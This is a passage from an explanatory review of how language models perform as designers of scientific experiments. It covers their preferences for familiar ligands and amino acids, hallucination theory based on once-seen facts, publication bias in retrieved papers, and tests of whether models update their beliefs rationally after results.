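Aspuru-Guzik, Hein and their colleagues raised the same concern in their work on an automated system for a different palladium coupling. They found that the choice of phosphorus ligand was vital to the outcome, and they warn that chemists have so far made such choices by intuition, which may bias the experiments. Chemists therefore probably favor familiar ligands too, although GPT-5.4 seems to favor them unusually strongly.

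The game also suggests that such a preference need not do lasting harm. Shields and colleagues ran the optimiser again, starting from the players' first choices instead of random ones. It did better in the first round, but after that its progress was mostly the same as before. The optimiser keeps track of what it hasn't tested, and it was able to get past whatever bias the chemists' choices contained. GPT-5.4 had no such help when it chose all 50 designs itself, but Akke and colleagues report that it avoided CgMe-PPh even with access to a statistical tool.

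A second referee objected to an early version of the article because the researchers had not repeated their reactions, so a difference between 99% and 100% yield might mean nothing. This is a good reason not to rely on the exact order of the top few conditions, but a weaker reason to doubt that CgMe-PPh is the best of the twelve ligands, since an error would have had to favour it in all three of the best conditions. The same referee complained that the manuscript did not discuss why this ligand works or whether it would work for similar molecules. Without such an explanation, a chemist or a model would have had little basis for predicting the result from general principles.

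### Tryptophan in the enzyme that makes it

TrpB makes tryptophan by joining two smaller molecules, indole and serine. To measure how well its variants work, researchers put them into bacteria that cannot make tryptophan and supply the bacteria with indole. The better a variant works, the faster its bacteria multiply. Researchers sequence the population's DNA at several times to see which variants are becoming more common. Akke and colleagues took the results from *Active learning-assisted directed evolution* (J. Yang and colleagues, 2025).

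TrpB produces tryptophan and can also contain it, but tryptophan is a poor choice at the four positions the dataset covers. Among the best 1% of variants, it makes up only 0.2% of the amino acids at these positions, or roughly a dozen of some 6,400. An even mix of the twenty amino acids would include about 320.

GPT-5.4 did worse on this dataset when the prompt named the enzyme, TrpB, and its reasoning strongly favoured tryptophan. Akke and colleagues then compared the full prompt with a version that mentions only "an enzyme", pooling all five models. Naming TrpB raised tryptophan's share of the first batch from 0.048 to 0.065. The share of phenylalanine, which is also aromatic (it has a flat, ring-shaped side chain), rose from 0.050 to 0.060. The share of tyrosine, a third aromatic amino acid, did not change significantly. Every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured aromatic amino acids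 more when the prompt named the enzyme.

Aromatic amino acids do worse than average at these four positions, but the models often gave a sensible reason to expect them to help. Flat aromatic rings tend to stack on one another, and indole has such rings, so an aromatic amino acid nearby might help hold it in place. A biochemist could easily make the same argument.

The effect is also small. A first batch contains ten variants with four positions each, or 40 amino acids, so the rise from 0.048 to 0.065 adds less than one tryptophan per batch. Most of the mismatch with the measurements was present even without the enzyme's name. At 0.048, tryptophan was already about 24 times as common in the models' proposals as in the best variants, because the models spread their choices almost evenly across the amino acids. This looks more like a lack of information than a false belief, since no model could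 be expected to predict which amino acids suit four particular positions in an enzyme it can't identify.

The statistics also call for some caution. Akke and colleagues noticed the preference for tryptophan in the reasoning before testing for it in the same campaigns, and they used a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase. Both practices make a chance pattern more likely to appear significant. The tryptophan result probably holds anyway, because its reported p-value is about 0.0001. The phenylalanine result is less secure, with a p-value of 0.003.

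A bigger problem is that the two prompts differ in more than the enzyme's name. The full version describes the reaction with indole and the growth experiment. It also describes the score as combining "stability and binding affinity", a phrase that appears in the prompt for the antibody-binding protein GB1 as well and doesn't fit a test of enzyme activity. The version without the name omits this phrase and describes the score as a proxy for enzyme activity. Adding aromatic amino acids would be a reasonable way to maximise binding in an enzyme that binds indole. So the comparison shows that the fuller description changed the models' choices, but not whether the cause was recalled information about TrpB, inference from the word "indole", or the misleading instruction.

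Experimental results weakened the preference. Across all ten rounds combined, tryptophan's share no longer differed significantly between the two prompts. But the models never completely stopped proposing tryptophan and phenylalanine, even as evidence against them accumulated.

### Starting with two metals

Splitting water with electricity produces hydrogen at one electrode and oxygen at the other. The oxygen reaction is slow and wastes energy, so chemists look for metal mixtures that speed it up. Akke and colleagues used measurements that Rohr and colleagues published in *Benchmarking the acceleration of materials discovery by sequential learning* (2020). Each mixture contains up to four of six metals, in proportions that vary in steps of 10%.

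The number of possible mixtures grows quickly with the number of metals:

| Metals in the mixture | Ways to choose the metals | Ways to divide the amounts | Mixtures | Share of all mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15 | 9 | 135 | 6.4% |
| 3 | 20 | 36 | 720 | 33.9% |
| 4 | 15 | 84 | 1,260 | 59.4% |

The best catalysts in the dataset are mostly mixtures of four metals, but all five models tended to start with mixtures of two. They chose two-metal mixtures between 18% and 25% of the time, about three to four times as often as random selection would. Akke and colleagues attribute much of the models' poor performance on the dataset to this tendency. The table helps explain why it put the models at such a disadvantage to the statistical methods, which began with five mixtures picked at random. On average, three of those five would contain four metals, as most of the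 best catalysts do.

Unlike the problems with the ligand and the enzyme, this habit does not seem to depend on recognising a name. The reported range combines results from all three versions of the prompt, including the disguised one, and from models with and without reasoning or a statistical tool. A bias in the chemical literature is therefore an unlikely explanation, and a general preference for simple first steps fits better.

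It is also doubtful whether the models' choices reflect beliefs that contradict the published results. A chemist who expects the best catalyst to contain more than two metals might still start with two, because the results are easier to interpret. Akke and colleagues think this strategy would probably be good advice for a human too, though they did not test any people on this dataset. The models' written reasoning doesn't settle the question, because the hypotheses they stated about these mixtures were too broad to score. The researchers therefore left the catalysts out of their analysis of beliefs.

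## How does the training text shape what models expect?

GPT-5.4's preference for X-Phos could come from its training text in two ways. The text may mention the better ligand so rarely that the model learned almost nothing about it, or it may present X-Phos more often or more favourably than its yields in this reaction justify. Errors from rare mentions can go in any direction, whereas errors from biased text all go the same way. Researchers have tested a mathematical theory of the first kind of error on small models. The support for the second explanation is mostly arguments and indirect evidence.

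### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that rare facts can make false statements unavoidable, even if everything in the training text is true. If 10,000 documents each state one fact, and 2,000 of these facts appear in only one document, then a document removed at random has a 20% chance of stating a fact that none of the others states. A new document from the same source should therefore also have about a 20% chance of stating a fact that isn't in the collection. The paper's argument starts with this calculation, which statisticians call the Good–Turing estimate.

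If a model trained on the collection produces output that resembles it, about 20% of the model's statements will be new too, but the collection can't be used to determine which of them are true. In Kalai and Vempala's example, knowing that one person had a tuna sandwich for lunch on Tuesday doesn't help predict what someone else had on Wednesday. For every true statement of this kind there are a huge number of plausible false ones, so nearly all of the model's new statements will be false.

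The theorem applies to calibrated models, but calibration here concerns how often a model produces a statement, not the probability it gives when someone asks. Take all the statements that a model produces with roughly the same probability. If the model is calibrated, that probability matches how often such statements occur in the source, on average. A model that only repeated facts from its training text would avoid false statements, but it would be badly calibrated, because it would never say anything new. Calibration error therefore lowers the floor:

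$$\text{false statements} \;\ge\; \text{once-seen share} - \text{calibration error} - \frac{3}{\delta R} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of documents, $R$ is the number of false statements for each true one, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a once-seen share of 0.20 and a calibration error of 0.05, the floor is about 0.15 if we ignore the last two terms. The last term is tiny for a collection as large as the web, but for 10,000 documents and a guarantee that holds 99% of the time, it is about 0.06, which lowers the floor to about 0.09.

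The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Each document states at most one fact of the relevant kind, and the documents are independent samples from a source that doesn't change.
- The training text contains no false statements.
- False statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- After training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. (A weaker version lets some be more likely than others, up to a fixed ratio.)

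Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that a version of the theorem with weaker assumptions about unseen statements gives no lower bound once the training text is too large relative to the number of those statements.

Reaction yields fit these assumptions poorly. Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch, from systematic ones, such as which of two numbers is larger. A model can learn the rule behind a systematic fact, so there is no statistical reason for it to get such facts wrong. Yields fall somewhere in between, because patterns such as the usual benefits of a bulky ligand make some unseen yields more likely than others. False yields also don't outnumber true ones by enough. For a fixed set of reactions with yields rounded to the nearest per cent, there are about 100 wrong values for each right one. The term $3/(\delta R)$ is then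 about 3 at 99% confidence, while the once-seen share can't exceed 1, so the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem still gives a reason to distrust a model on isolated details that one paper reports and no rule predicts, but not on facts that appear many times.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory in simulations. Changing how many facts appeared only once changed the rate of false statements in the predicted direction. But the size of the effect varied a lot with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so we shouldn't treat the floor as a forecast of the actual error rate.

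The theorem also constrains finished chatbots less than models fresh from their main training run. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice test were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala see this as consistent with their theory, since such training can reduce false statements while worsening calibration. In a talk called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) argues that the later training often penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer, which destroys calibration and encourages confident guessing. In either case, the calibration error grows and the floor drops. If the error rose from 0.05 to 0.25 in the example above, the floor would fall to zero.

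### Discoveries among the errors

If all unseen statements were equally likely to be true, a model could almost never discover anything, because false statements would vastly outnumber true ones. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) therefore drop this assumption and divide unseen statements into a small frontier of plausible candidates and a vast number of arbitrary ones. A candidate on the frontier has a real chance of being true, but the training text doesn't settle whether it is. An example might be the claim that a new material is stable, when it resembles materials known to be stable.

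Let γ be the average chance that a frontier candidate is true, weighted by how often the model proposes it. The expected ratio of discoveries to errors among these candidates is then

$$\frac{\text{discoveries}}{\text{errors}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The model makes one discovery for every four errors if γ is 0.2, and one for every error if γ is 0.5. A model could improve this ratio by proposing only safe candidates, but its discoveries would then be less surprising.

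The once-seen share limits how many discoveries to expect in total. Suppose that each frontier candidate has a 10% to 30% chance of being true, and that half of the model's new statements fall on the frontier. With the earlier once-seen share of 0.20 and calibration error of 0.05, and again ignoring the small terms, discoveries make up at least 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.75% of the model's output and at most 0.3 × (0.20 + 0.05) = 7.5%. These bounds differ tenfold even with invented inputs, and Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the real chances are hard to estimate. Their experiments therefore test whether discoveries increase with the once-seen share, not whether they reach a particular number.

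For the materials experiment, they trained two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b, on the November 2024 version of a public database called the Materials Project. Each question listed the elements in a material, some properties, and the geometry of its crystal with the identities of the atoms removed. The model had to give the exact formula. The test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version of the database, after both models' knowledge ended. (The database consists largely of calculated properties, so this is not a test on wet-lab outcomes.)

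The researchers varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. Each training set had 10,000 examples. The models then trained on another 4,000 examples with the same share, which also included written reasoning from Claude Opus 5. With 16 attempts per question, gpt-oss-20b found the correct formula for 21.3% of the test materials when that share was 0%, 22.5% when it was 50% and 27.8% when it was 100%. Most of the gain came above 50%, and the gain from 0% to 50% was barely larger than its standard error.

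The genomics experiment used measurements from living cells. Each question gave a 200-letter stretch of human DNA and the desired change in how strongly it activates a reporter gene in three cancer cell lines. The model had to identify the single edit that produced this change. Training used 20,000 examples and then another 4,000. An example counted as once-seen if it shared no more than 150 letters with any other. Both models found more of the correct edits as the share of once-seen examples increased, whether they had one attempt or 16.

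A training set with more once-seen combinations usually has more distinct combinations overall, which could explain the result. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by building sets of 10,000 materials that each contained 5,000 distinct combinations of elements, with once-seen shares from 0% to 40%. Discoveries still increased with the once-seen share, so the number of distinct combinations can't be the whole explanation.

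Some changes to the training weakened or removed the effect:

- When gpt-oss-20b went through the second set of materials three or five times instead of once, its discovery rate became roughly flat. Repetition helped at low once-seen shares and hurt at high ones, where calibration error also increased most.
- When it trained only on genomics, it did poorly on materials, and the once-seen share made no difference.
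- When it trained on both subjects, more once-seen DNA examples generally helped it find materials, but the improvement was uneven.

The main materials result, a gain from 21.3% to 27.8%, is also an interesting finding about training data, but it doesn't directly confirm the theorem. When the researchers tested the model on unseen materials from the 2024 database, both discoveries and errors increased with the once-seen share, as the theory predicts. But on the 2025 materials, 98–99% of the model's proposals were new whatever the once-seen share, so a higher share replaced errors with discoveries instead of producing more of both. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to how different the newer materials are, since 72% of them have combinations of elements that the training data lacked. The theorem doesn't cover such a shift.

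These results can't be applied directly to a frontier model like GPT-5.4. The researchers controlled only the last 14,000 training examples for materials and 24,000 for genomics, and "once-seen" meant once within those small sets. Earlier training text had probably covered many of the same elements. Nobody outside OpenAI can count how often a given result appeared in GPT-5.4's training text. Web text is also very repetitive, which may matter because repetition flattened the effect in the experiment. Frontier models also go through much more training after the main run, with unknown effects on their calibration. Uzunoglu and colleagues leave open how the effect changes across these stages.

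The rarity of CgMe-PPh could explain why GPT-5.4 had little information about it, but can't by itself explain why the model chose X-Phos so often. Something must also have led the model to favour X-Phos, whether for a good reason or a bad one.

### How accurate papers can mislead

*Publication bias* is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null or negative ones. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a comparison from psychology in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. Some of the gap may come from researchers choosing riskier questions when publication is certain, but probably not all of it.

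Publication bias can give a model a false impression even if every paper is accurate. Suppose chemists try 100 reactions, of which 40 work, and publish 36 of the successes and 18 of the failures. A model trained only on these papers would expect 67% of reactions to work instead of 40%. Training on more papers with the same bias would increase its confidence in the wrong rate. Real models are also trained on textbooks, trial registries and discussions of publication bias, so they might correct for some of this.

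If chemists leave out the same share of failures for every ligand, all the ligands look better than they are but their order stays the same. A model trained on those reports would overestimate how well the ligands work, but it wouldn't necessarily rank X-Phos first. Fame can change the order, because chemists try famous ligands more often. A ligand that works in 400 of 1,000 attempts will have far more published successes than one that works in 8 of 10, although the second seems more likely to work. A model that follows the number of favourable mentions will rank the first higher. Unreported failures and fame both distort the training data, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

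Publication bias can also affect a model's answer in two ways. A model with a search tool may retrieve a biased set of papers and summarise them faithfully. Or the bias may be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the model would then be too optimistic even if it retrieved no papers. We can't learn much about the second from studies of the first.

### When more reading makes the answers worse

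*When More Evidence Hurts* (Sun and Guo, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about retrieved papers. Sun and Guo took 140 questions about medical treatments from reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of clinical trials. According to the reviews, the treatment helped in 70 of the questions and had no effect in the other 70. These results come from patients rather than reactions or cell lines, but Cochrane reviews provide a large collection of carefully assessed null results, which is rare in chemistry.

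Sun and Guo first asked Claude Sonnet the questions without giving it any papers. In a second test, a model received ten abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They also built an agent that searches PubMed in steps, extracts causal claims, and updates its answer after each step. They recorded searches of up to 20 steps so they could compare different stopping points on the same evidence.

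| System | Correct when the treatment helps | Correct when it has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, no papers | 91.4% | 42.9% |
| Model given ten abstracts | 95.7% | 31.4% |
| Search agent, up to 3 steps | 81.4% | 47.1% |
| Search agent, up to 5 steps | 78.6% | 50.0% |
| Search agent, up to 10 steps | 82.9% | 42.9% |
| Search agent, up to 20 steps | 82.9% | 40.0% |
| Search agent with early stopping | 77.1% | 61.4% |

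Giving a model ten abstracts reduced the number of correct "no effect" answers from 30 to 22 out of 70. Extending the agent's search from 3 to 20 steps reduced the number from 33 to 28, after a small rise at five steps. Both differences are only a few questions, so the changes within individual searches are more convincing. By step 20, the agent had switched to a wrong answer on 46.9% of the no-effect questions it had answered correctly at some point, compared with 10.0% for treatments that help.

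Sun and Guo also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose each paper reports a positive result with probability ½ + *b*, even though the treatment does nothing, and the system goes with the majority. After *t* papers, the chance of a wrong answer is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\frac{b\sqrt{t}}{\sqrt{(\tfrac12+b)(\tfrac12-b)}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 60% of papers are positive, so that *b* is 0.1, a single paper misleads the system 60% of the time and a majority of 20 papers misleads it about 81% of the time. With enough papers, the wrong answer becomes almost certain. The result depends on positive papers being in the majority even for useless treatments. If they made up only 45%, more reading would help. It also depends on counting every paper equally, whereas a careful reviewer gives more weight to large, well-run trials.

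The agent's design may also explain part of the pattern. A similar system that searched only once got 98.6% of the no-effect questions right, but 15.7% of the others. It apparently answered "no effect" whenever it had too little evidence to conclude anything else. Some of the longer-running agent's early correct answers were probably also defaults, and even a slight bias in the literature would lead an agent to abandon those as it read more. Another published system, KGARevion, got 59 of the 70 no-effect questions wrong because it relies on a fixed database of medical relationships that has no way to record that a treatment does nothing.

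The agent lost correct answers more often on well-known subjects. It did so in 36.4% of the 33 questions whose treatment and outcome both matched a standard medical term, compared with 17.3% of the other 139 questions in this larger set. The well-known subjects also had about twice as many abstracts per question, which fits the idea that the agent loses more correct answers when it reads more of a biased literature.

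Sun and Guo show that retrieving more papers can make a system worse at recognising null results. Publication bias is a plausible cause, but the study had no comparison literature with the missing failures restored, so it can't separate this cause from the way the systems combine evidence. The practical advice to stop retrieving once the answer has settled is less uncertain, because doing so gave 61.4% accuracy on the no-effect questions and only slightly lowered accuracy on the others.

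*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that automated research could amplify publication bias. It starts with a "null result gap", the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that hold up. In psychology, about 92% of published hypotheses appear successful but only about 36% of results in a large replication project held up, a gap of 0.56. The estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are roughly 0.60 and 0.35. Besides publication bias, small samples and flexible analysis contribute to these gaps by producing results that don't replicate.

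Chauhan then considers three stages of an automated system: a search that favours positive papers, a model that turns them into a tidier story than they support, and an automated reviewer that rewards confident, novel claims. Chauhan assigns them multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which combine to about 2.18. The paper acknowledges that these are assumptions loosely based on related studies, not measurements of a working system. Lowering all three to 1.1 still gives 1.33, but this isn't much reassurance, because the definition doesn't allow a multiplier below 1. It therefore can't represent a stage that reduces bias, such as a search tool that looks specifically for failed replications.

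Chauhan's examples are more persuasive than the index. One is ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs out with use. A large replication published in 2016 found little support for it, but a system that retrieved only the early, positive studies could still propose new research on it. Several systems might then cite one another's reports as if they were independent confirmations, and the false claim would look better supported each time, even if no system made anything up. Chauhan also cites a study in which GPT-4o mini assessed the quality of 217 papers that had been retracted or had other serious problems. None of its 6,510 assessments mentioned those problems. Chauhan proposes remedies that include searchable databases of null results and tests that penalise systems for relying on retracted papers.

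### Do models expect too much success?

Lee hypothesizes that the bias also affects a model's weights, so that a model trained mostly on reports of successes will expect most experiments to succeed. To test this, Lee proposes showing several models only what was known at the start of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and asking how likely each trial was to succeed. If Lee is right, the models will give failed trials too high a probability of success. A second experiment would check whether adding records of related failures to the prompt improves the predictions.

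No one appears to have published a test of exactly this kind. The closest is Fezzi's *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), which asked four models how likely each of 675 Phase 3 cancer trials was to run to completion. Of these trials, 75.4% did. The models' average forecasts were 66% for Claude Opus 5.5, 67% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 69% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 71% for GPT-5.5. All four were too pessimistic, the opposite of what Lee expects.

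This isn't a refutation, mainly because a trial can run to the end and find no benefit. Trials also stop for many reasons besides lack of efficacy, which was the stated cause for only 15.7% of the stopped trials in Fezzi's full dataset. A model could therefore overestimate how often drugs work while underestimating how often trials finish.

The models also had information that no one would have at the start of a trial. The prompts included the number of patients who had actually enrolled, which tends to be low when a trial stops early. The models had evidently memorised many of the trials too, because they could give the correct registration number for 43% to 69% of them from the design alone, with the title, registration number and enrolment removed. Their recall of outcomes was skewed towards failure, and between 30% and 53% of the trials that a model recalled as having stopped had actually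 finished. These errors don't look like the result of training on too many reports of success.

Igoe and colleagues found that models assigned overly low probabilities to biological hypotheses, which is also evidence against the idea that models generally expect experiments to succeed. A model could still be too optimistic about other kinds of experiment, such as reactions with a famous ligand.

Some findings do fit Lee's hypothesis. Without being given any papers, Claude Sonnet got only 30 of Sun and Guo's 70 questions right when the correct answer was "no effect". Sun and Guo attribute this to publication bias in its training text, but they didn't test that explanation. A model might also assume that researchers wouldn't review a treatment unless it had shown some promise, or it might tend to give positive answers.

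Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, compared the hypotheses that scientists and models propose. They extracted the central puzzle and the scientists' hypotheses from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, then gave 26 models the puzzle and some context. The scientists predicted that an effect would be absent in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had predicted an absent effect, none of the models did.

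Bao and colleagues suggest publication bias as one possible reason. Another is the later training that makes models agreeable, but base models, which haven't had this training, didn't consistently propose more null hypotheses. That makes the original training text a somewhat more likely source. This doesn't show that the models believe effects are more common than they are. They may instead have learned that scientists usually propose effects because null results are harder to publish and less exciting. The authors' own figure of 0.8% suggests that people also favor proposing effects, whatever they expect to find.

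Researchers have shown that retrieved papers can push a system away from correct null results, but not that publication bias has made models' own expectations too optimistic. Lee cites work by Toniato and colleagues, who improved a language model's predictions of chemical reaction outcomes by including failed reactions in its training. Failed reactions therefore contain useful information, but a model trained without them is not necessarily too optimistic.

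To investigate the cause, Lee also suggests comparing the models' errors with the amount of publication bias in several fields of medicine. Researchers could measure that bias using trial registries, which record studies whether or not anyone publishes the results. If publication bias is responsible, models should overestimate success most in the fields where it is strongest.

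## Do models correct themselves when shown contrary results?

A wrong expectation does little harm if a model gives it up after the first contrary results. Researchers disagree about whether models do this. Some found that models ignore experimental results, and others found that they overreact to them.

### Shuffled outcomes

One way to test whether a model uses results is to give it false ones. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, did this with five published gene screens. In each screen, researchers switched off more than 18,000 genes, one at a time, and recorded the effect on cells. One screen measured how much interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein, the cells made. Genes with a large enough effect count as hits.

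The model picked 128 genes in each of five rounds and received their recorded outcomes before the next round. In a second set of runs, the researchers first shuffled the outcomes among the genes, so the numbers and hit labels were realistic but attached to the wrong genes. The table gives the average number of hits after five rounds, with true outcomes first and shuffled ones second. It also includes random choice and linear UCB, a statistical method that fits a linear model to descriptors of the genes and favours genes whose predictions are high or very uncertain.

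| Screen | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Random choice | Linear UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 39.4 / 37.0 | 33.2 / 29.0 | 59.4 / 57.6 | 23.8 | 110 |
| IFNG | 44.0 / 51.0 | 26.2 / 32.4 | 78.8 / 79.4 | 26.0 | 98 |
| Carnevale | 32.4 / 31.6 | 27.2 / 29.0 | 43.8 / 42.0 | 35.0 | 51 |
| Sanchez | 23.2 / 30.8 | 26.4 / 24.2 | 31.6 / 33.8 | 32.2 | 75 |
| Sanchez Down | 43.6 / 45.0 | 26.0 / 35.4 | 51.8 / 57.6 | 34.6 | 87 |
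| Total | 182.6 / 195.4 | 139.0 / 150.0 | 265.4 / 270.4 | 151.6 | 421 |

All three models found slightly more hits in total with false outcomes than with true ones. These differences are probably noise, since each average covers only five runs. The scores also seem hard to reproduce. The developers of the prompting system reported 60.7 hits for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the Sanchez screen, but Gupta and colleagues got 31.6 with the same code, possibly because the model had changed.

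Claude 3.5 Sonnet still found about 75% more hits than random choice. That advantage came from what it evidently already knew about which genes matter, not from the results. The test of Qwen2 is less informative because the model found fewer hits than random choice even with true outcomes, so its performance had little room to fall when the results became useless.

Linear UCB found 421 hits in total, which suggests that the true outcomes contained useful information. But a Gaussian process, the usual model in Bayesian optimisation, found fewer hits than random choice on four of the five screens. The paper's claim that such classical methods consistently beat language models is therefore too strong.

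Gupta and colleagues conclude that current models don't really use the results in their prompts to design experiments, and they recommend combining a model's prior knowledge with a separate search method. In their hybrid, the model names five promising genes and a program tests the untested genes most similar to those. With Claude Sonnet 4, one version found about 454 hits on the same five screens. When random genes replaced the model's suggestions, the total fell to about 240.

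Their general conclusion is broader than the shuffling test supports, because they report that test only for gene screens and for three models released in 2024, two of them small. Later work found evidence against it. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) removed the hit labels from similar gene screens, and every language model tested did worse, though a system trained specifically to learn from such labels still learned from them better. In *Prior or Feedback?* (2026), Chan and Mora Jimenez asked a model to tune neural networks that approximate the equations of physics. When they swapped the scores among settings the model had already tried, its next proposal changed in every case. Rewriting the prompt without changing the scores had no comparable effect overall. So at least some recent models do respond to results, but these tests don't show whether they respond by the right amount.

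### What a rational update looks like

Akke and colleagues tracked the models' beliefs throughout their optimisation campaigns. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, extracted about 674,000 beliefs from 13,484 reasoning traces. Each belief was a probability that an option belongs to the best design. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with beliefs inferred from the models' choices.

They could then test whether the updates were rational without knowing the right answer. Suppose a chemist thinks a ligand has a 0.3 chance of being the best one, and that the next batch will move her to either 0.6 or 0.2. If she is rational, she must give the rise a probability of one quarter, because 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3. If she thought the rise was more likely than that, her expected future belief would be above 0.3, and she should raise her belief now. She can expect her belief to change, but the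 possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, must cancel out. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*.

One test of this property fits a straight line to many updates:

$$\Delta b = M\,b + c + \text{error}$$

Here $b$ is the belief before the update, $\Delta b$ is the change and $c$ is a constant. For a rational agent, the slope $M$ is zero. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise further, which is a sign of *entrenchment*, or clinging to the prior. A negative slope means high beliefs tend to fall back, which is a sign of *overreaction*, or moving too far in response to earlier results.

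Akke and colleagues also compared how far the models' beliefs moved with how much their uncertainty fell. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability across all options, and uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For a rational agent, average movement equals the average reduction in uncertainty.

The chemist's case shows the balance if we treat "this ligand" and "some other ligand" as the two options. The rise produces a movement of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 and the fall produces 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, for a weighted average of 0.06. Her uncertainty starts at 0.42 and ends at 0.48 after the rise or 0.32 after the fall, so it also drops by 0.06 on average. If a model's beliefs swing back and forth without becoming more certain, their movement will exceed the reduction in uncertainty.

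Errors in reading beliefs can make a rational agent look as if it overreacts. If the judge overestimates a belief in one round, its next estimate will probably be lower, which looks like a reversal. Akke and colleagues derived a correction and tested it on a simulated rational agent, where it changed the slope from −0.035 to 0.002, close enough to zero. The correction assumes that errors in different rounds are unrelated. If the judge tends to repeat a mistake for a few rounds, some of the bias will remain.

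### The first results move beliefs most

After this correction, the models overreacted in every round and with all three versions of the prompt. The first results moved their beliefs roughly three times as far as later results did. Akke and colleagues infer that the first batch replaces most of the models' prior beliefs, and conclude that their beliefs do not become entrenched in this setting.

Beliefs moved further than the reduction in uncertainty justified, which is evidence of overreaction. A large first shift alone would not be, because new results teach the most when little is known. The overreaction may be related to how little each batch of five yields reveals about 1,728 combinations. Akke and colleagues cite card-drawing experiments in which both people and language models overreacted to weak signals.

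It is hard to rule out that the models started out overconfident. The balance in the chemist's example holds only if the rise happens a quarter of the time. If the ligand is less promising than she thinks, her belief will fall more often than she expects, even if she responds to each result correctly. The simulated agent had a correct prior, so it doesn't test this possibility. Mistaken chemistry is an unlikely explanation, because the overreaction also appeared with the disguised prompts, and a model has no chemical expectations about a type of car. But a model might still favour one car over the others for no good reason.

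The beliefs calculated from choices also indicated overreaction, but this adds less support than it seems to, because a model that deliberately tests one ligand after another will look as if its beliefs have changed.

### Clustering around tested designs

Shuffling the results made no difference in the gene screens, which is puzzling if models overreact to results. Akke and colleagues suggest that the models were sensitive to feedback but picked new candidates close to those already in the prompt. Shuffling changes the outcomes but not the list of tested genes. The model had also used its prior to choose the first genes on that list, so staying close to them would preserve much of the prior's advantage even when the outcomes were shuffled.

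In their own campaigns, the researchers measured how many components of each new design differed from the designs already tested. With reasoning on, the models stayed closer to earlier designs than every statistical method did except one, which changes only a single component of the best design so far. With reasoning off, the models moved somewhat further from earlier designs.

The models didn't seem to intend this. They discussed exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, and usually included at least one of the options they said they wanted to explore. But traces that stated a stronger wish to explore did not lead to more novel designs. Akke and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt telling the models to consider every candidate and try to reduce uncertainty, but none of the measures of exploration changed significantly.

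Clustering and overreaction are slightly hard to reconcile, because overreaction means that outcomes affect a model's beliefs a lot, while clustering explains the shuffling result only if outcomes have little effect on its choices. Both could be true if a model changes its opinion of individual options but keeps building new designs from combinations it has already seen. Akke and colleagues did not shuffle outcomes in their own campaigns, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. The age of the models that Gupta and colleagues tested seems at least as likely an explanation, because newer models performed worse without hit labels.

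Akke and colleagues tested whether the list of past results causes the clustering by removing it from the prompts of agents that could consult a statistical tool. The tool's recommendations still gave the agents information from earlier experiments. Without the list, the agents chose uncertain designs more often, at about the same rate as a statistical method that explores by random sampling. Their choices also better matched their stated aim to explore.

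Removing the list hardly changed the models' scores. On the scale where random choice scores 0 and the best statistical method scores 1, the average score of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed by between −0.06 and +0.02 with full names, and by between −0.02 and +0.05 with disguised names (95% intervals). Scores rose on some datasets and fell on others. Staying close to earlier designs may help where good designs resemble one another and hurt where they differ widely, but seven datasets are too few to confirm this.

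Agents did do worse in one variant, which kept the tool's usual filters for including or excluding particular options but removed the list of results. They imposed the same preferences round after round because they couldn't see what they had already filtered. With full names, this lowered the score by up to 0.09, so Akke and colleagues switched the filters off in the main version of the test. The lower score suggests that seeing past results helps a model move away from its prior, even if it also makes the model search too narrowly.

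### How large an update should be

Igoe and colleagues tested updates against real outcomes. They gave models a biological hypothesis, added up to 16 related results one at a time, and asked for a new probability after each. They measure each update in *decibans*, a unit based on odds, where the odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false:

$$w = 10\log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{new odds}}{\text{old odds}}\right)$$

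When a belief moves from 0.5 to 0.8, its odds rise from 1 to 4, an update of about 6 decibans. If the evidence justified only 3 decibans, the odds should have risen to 2 and the belief to about 0.67.

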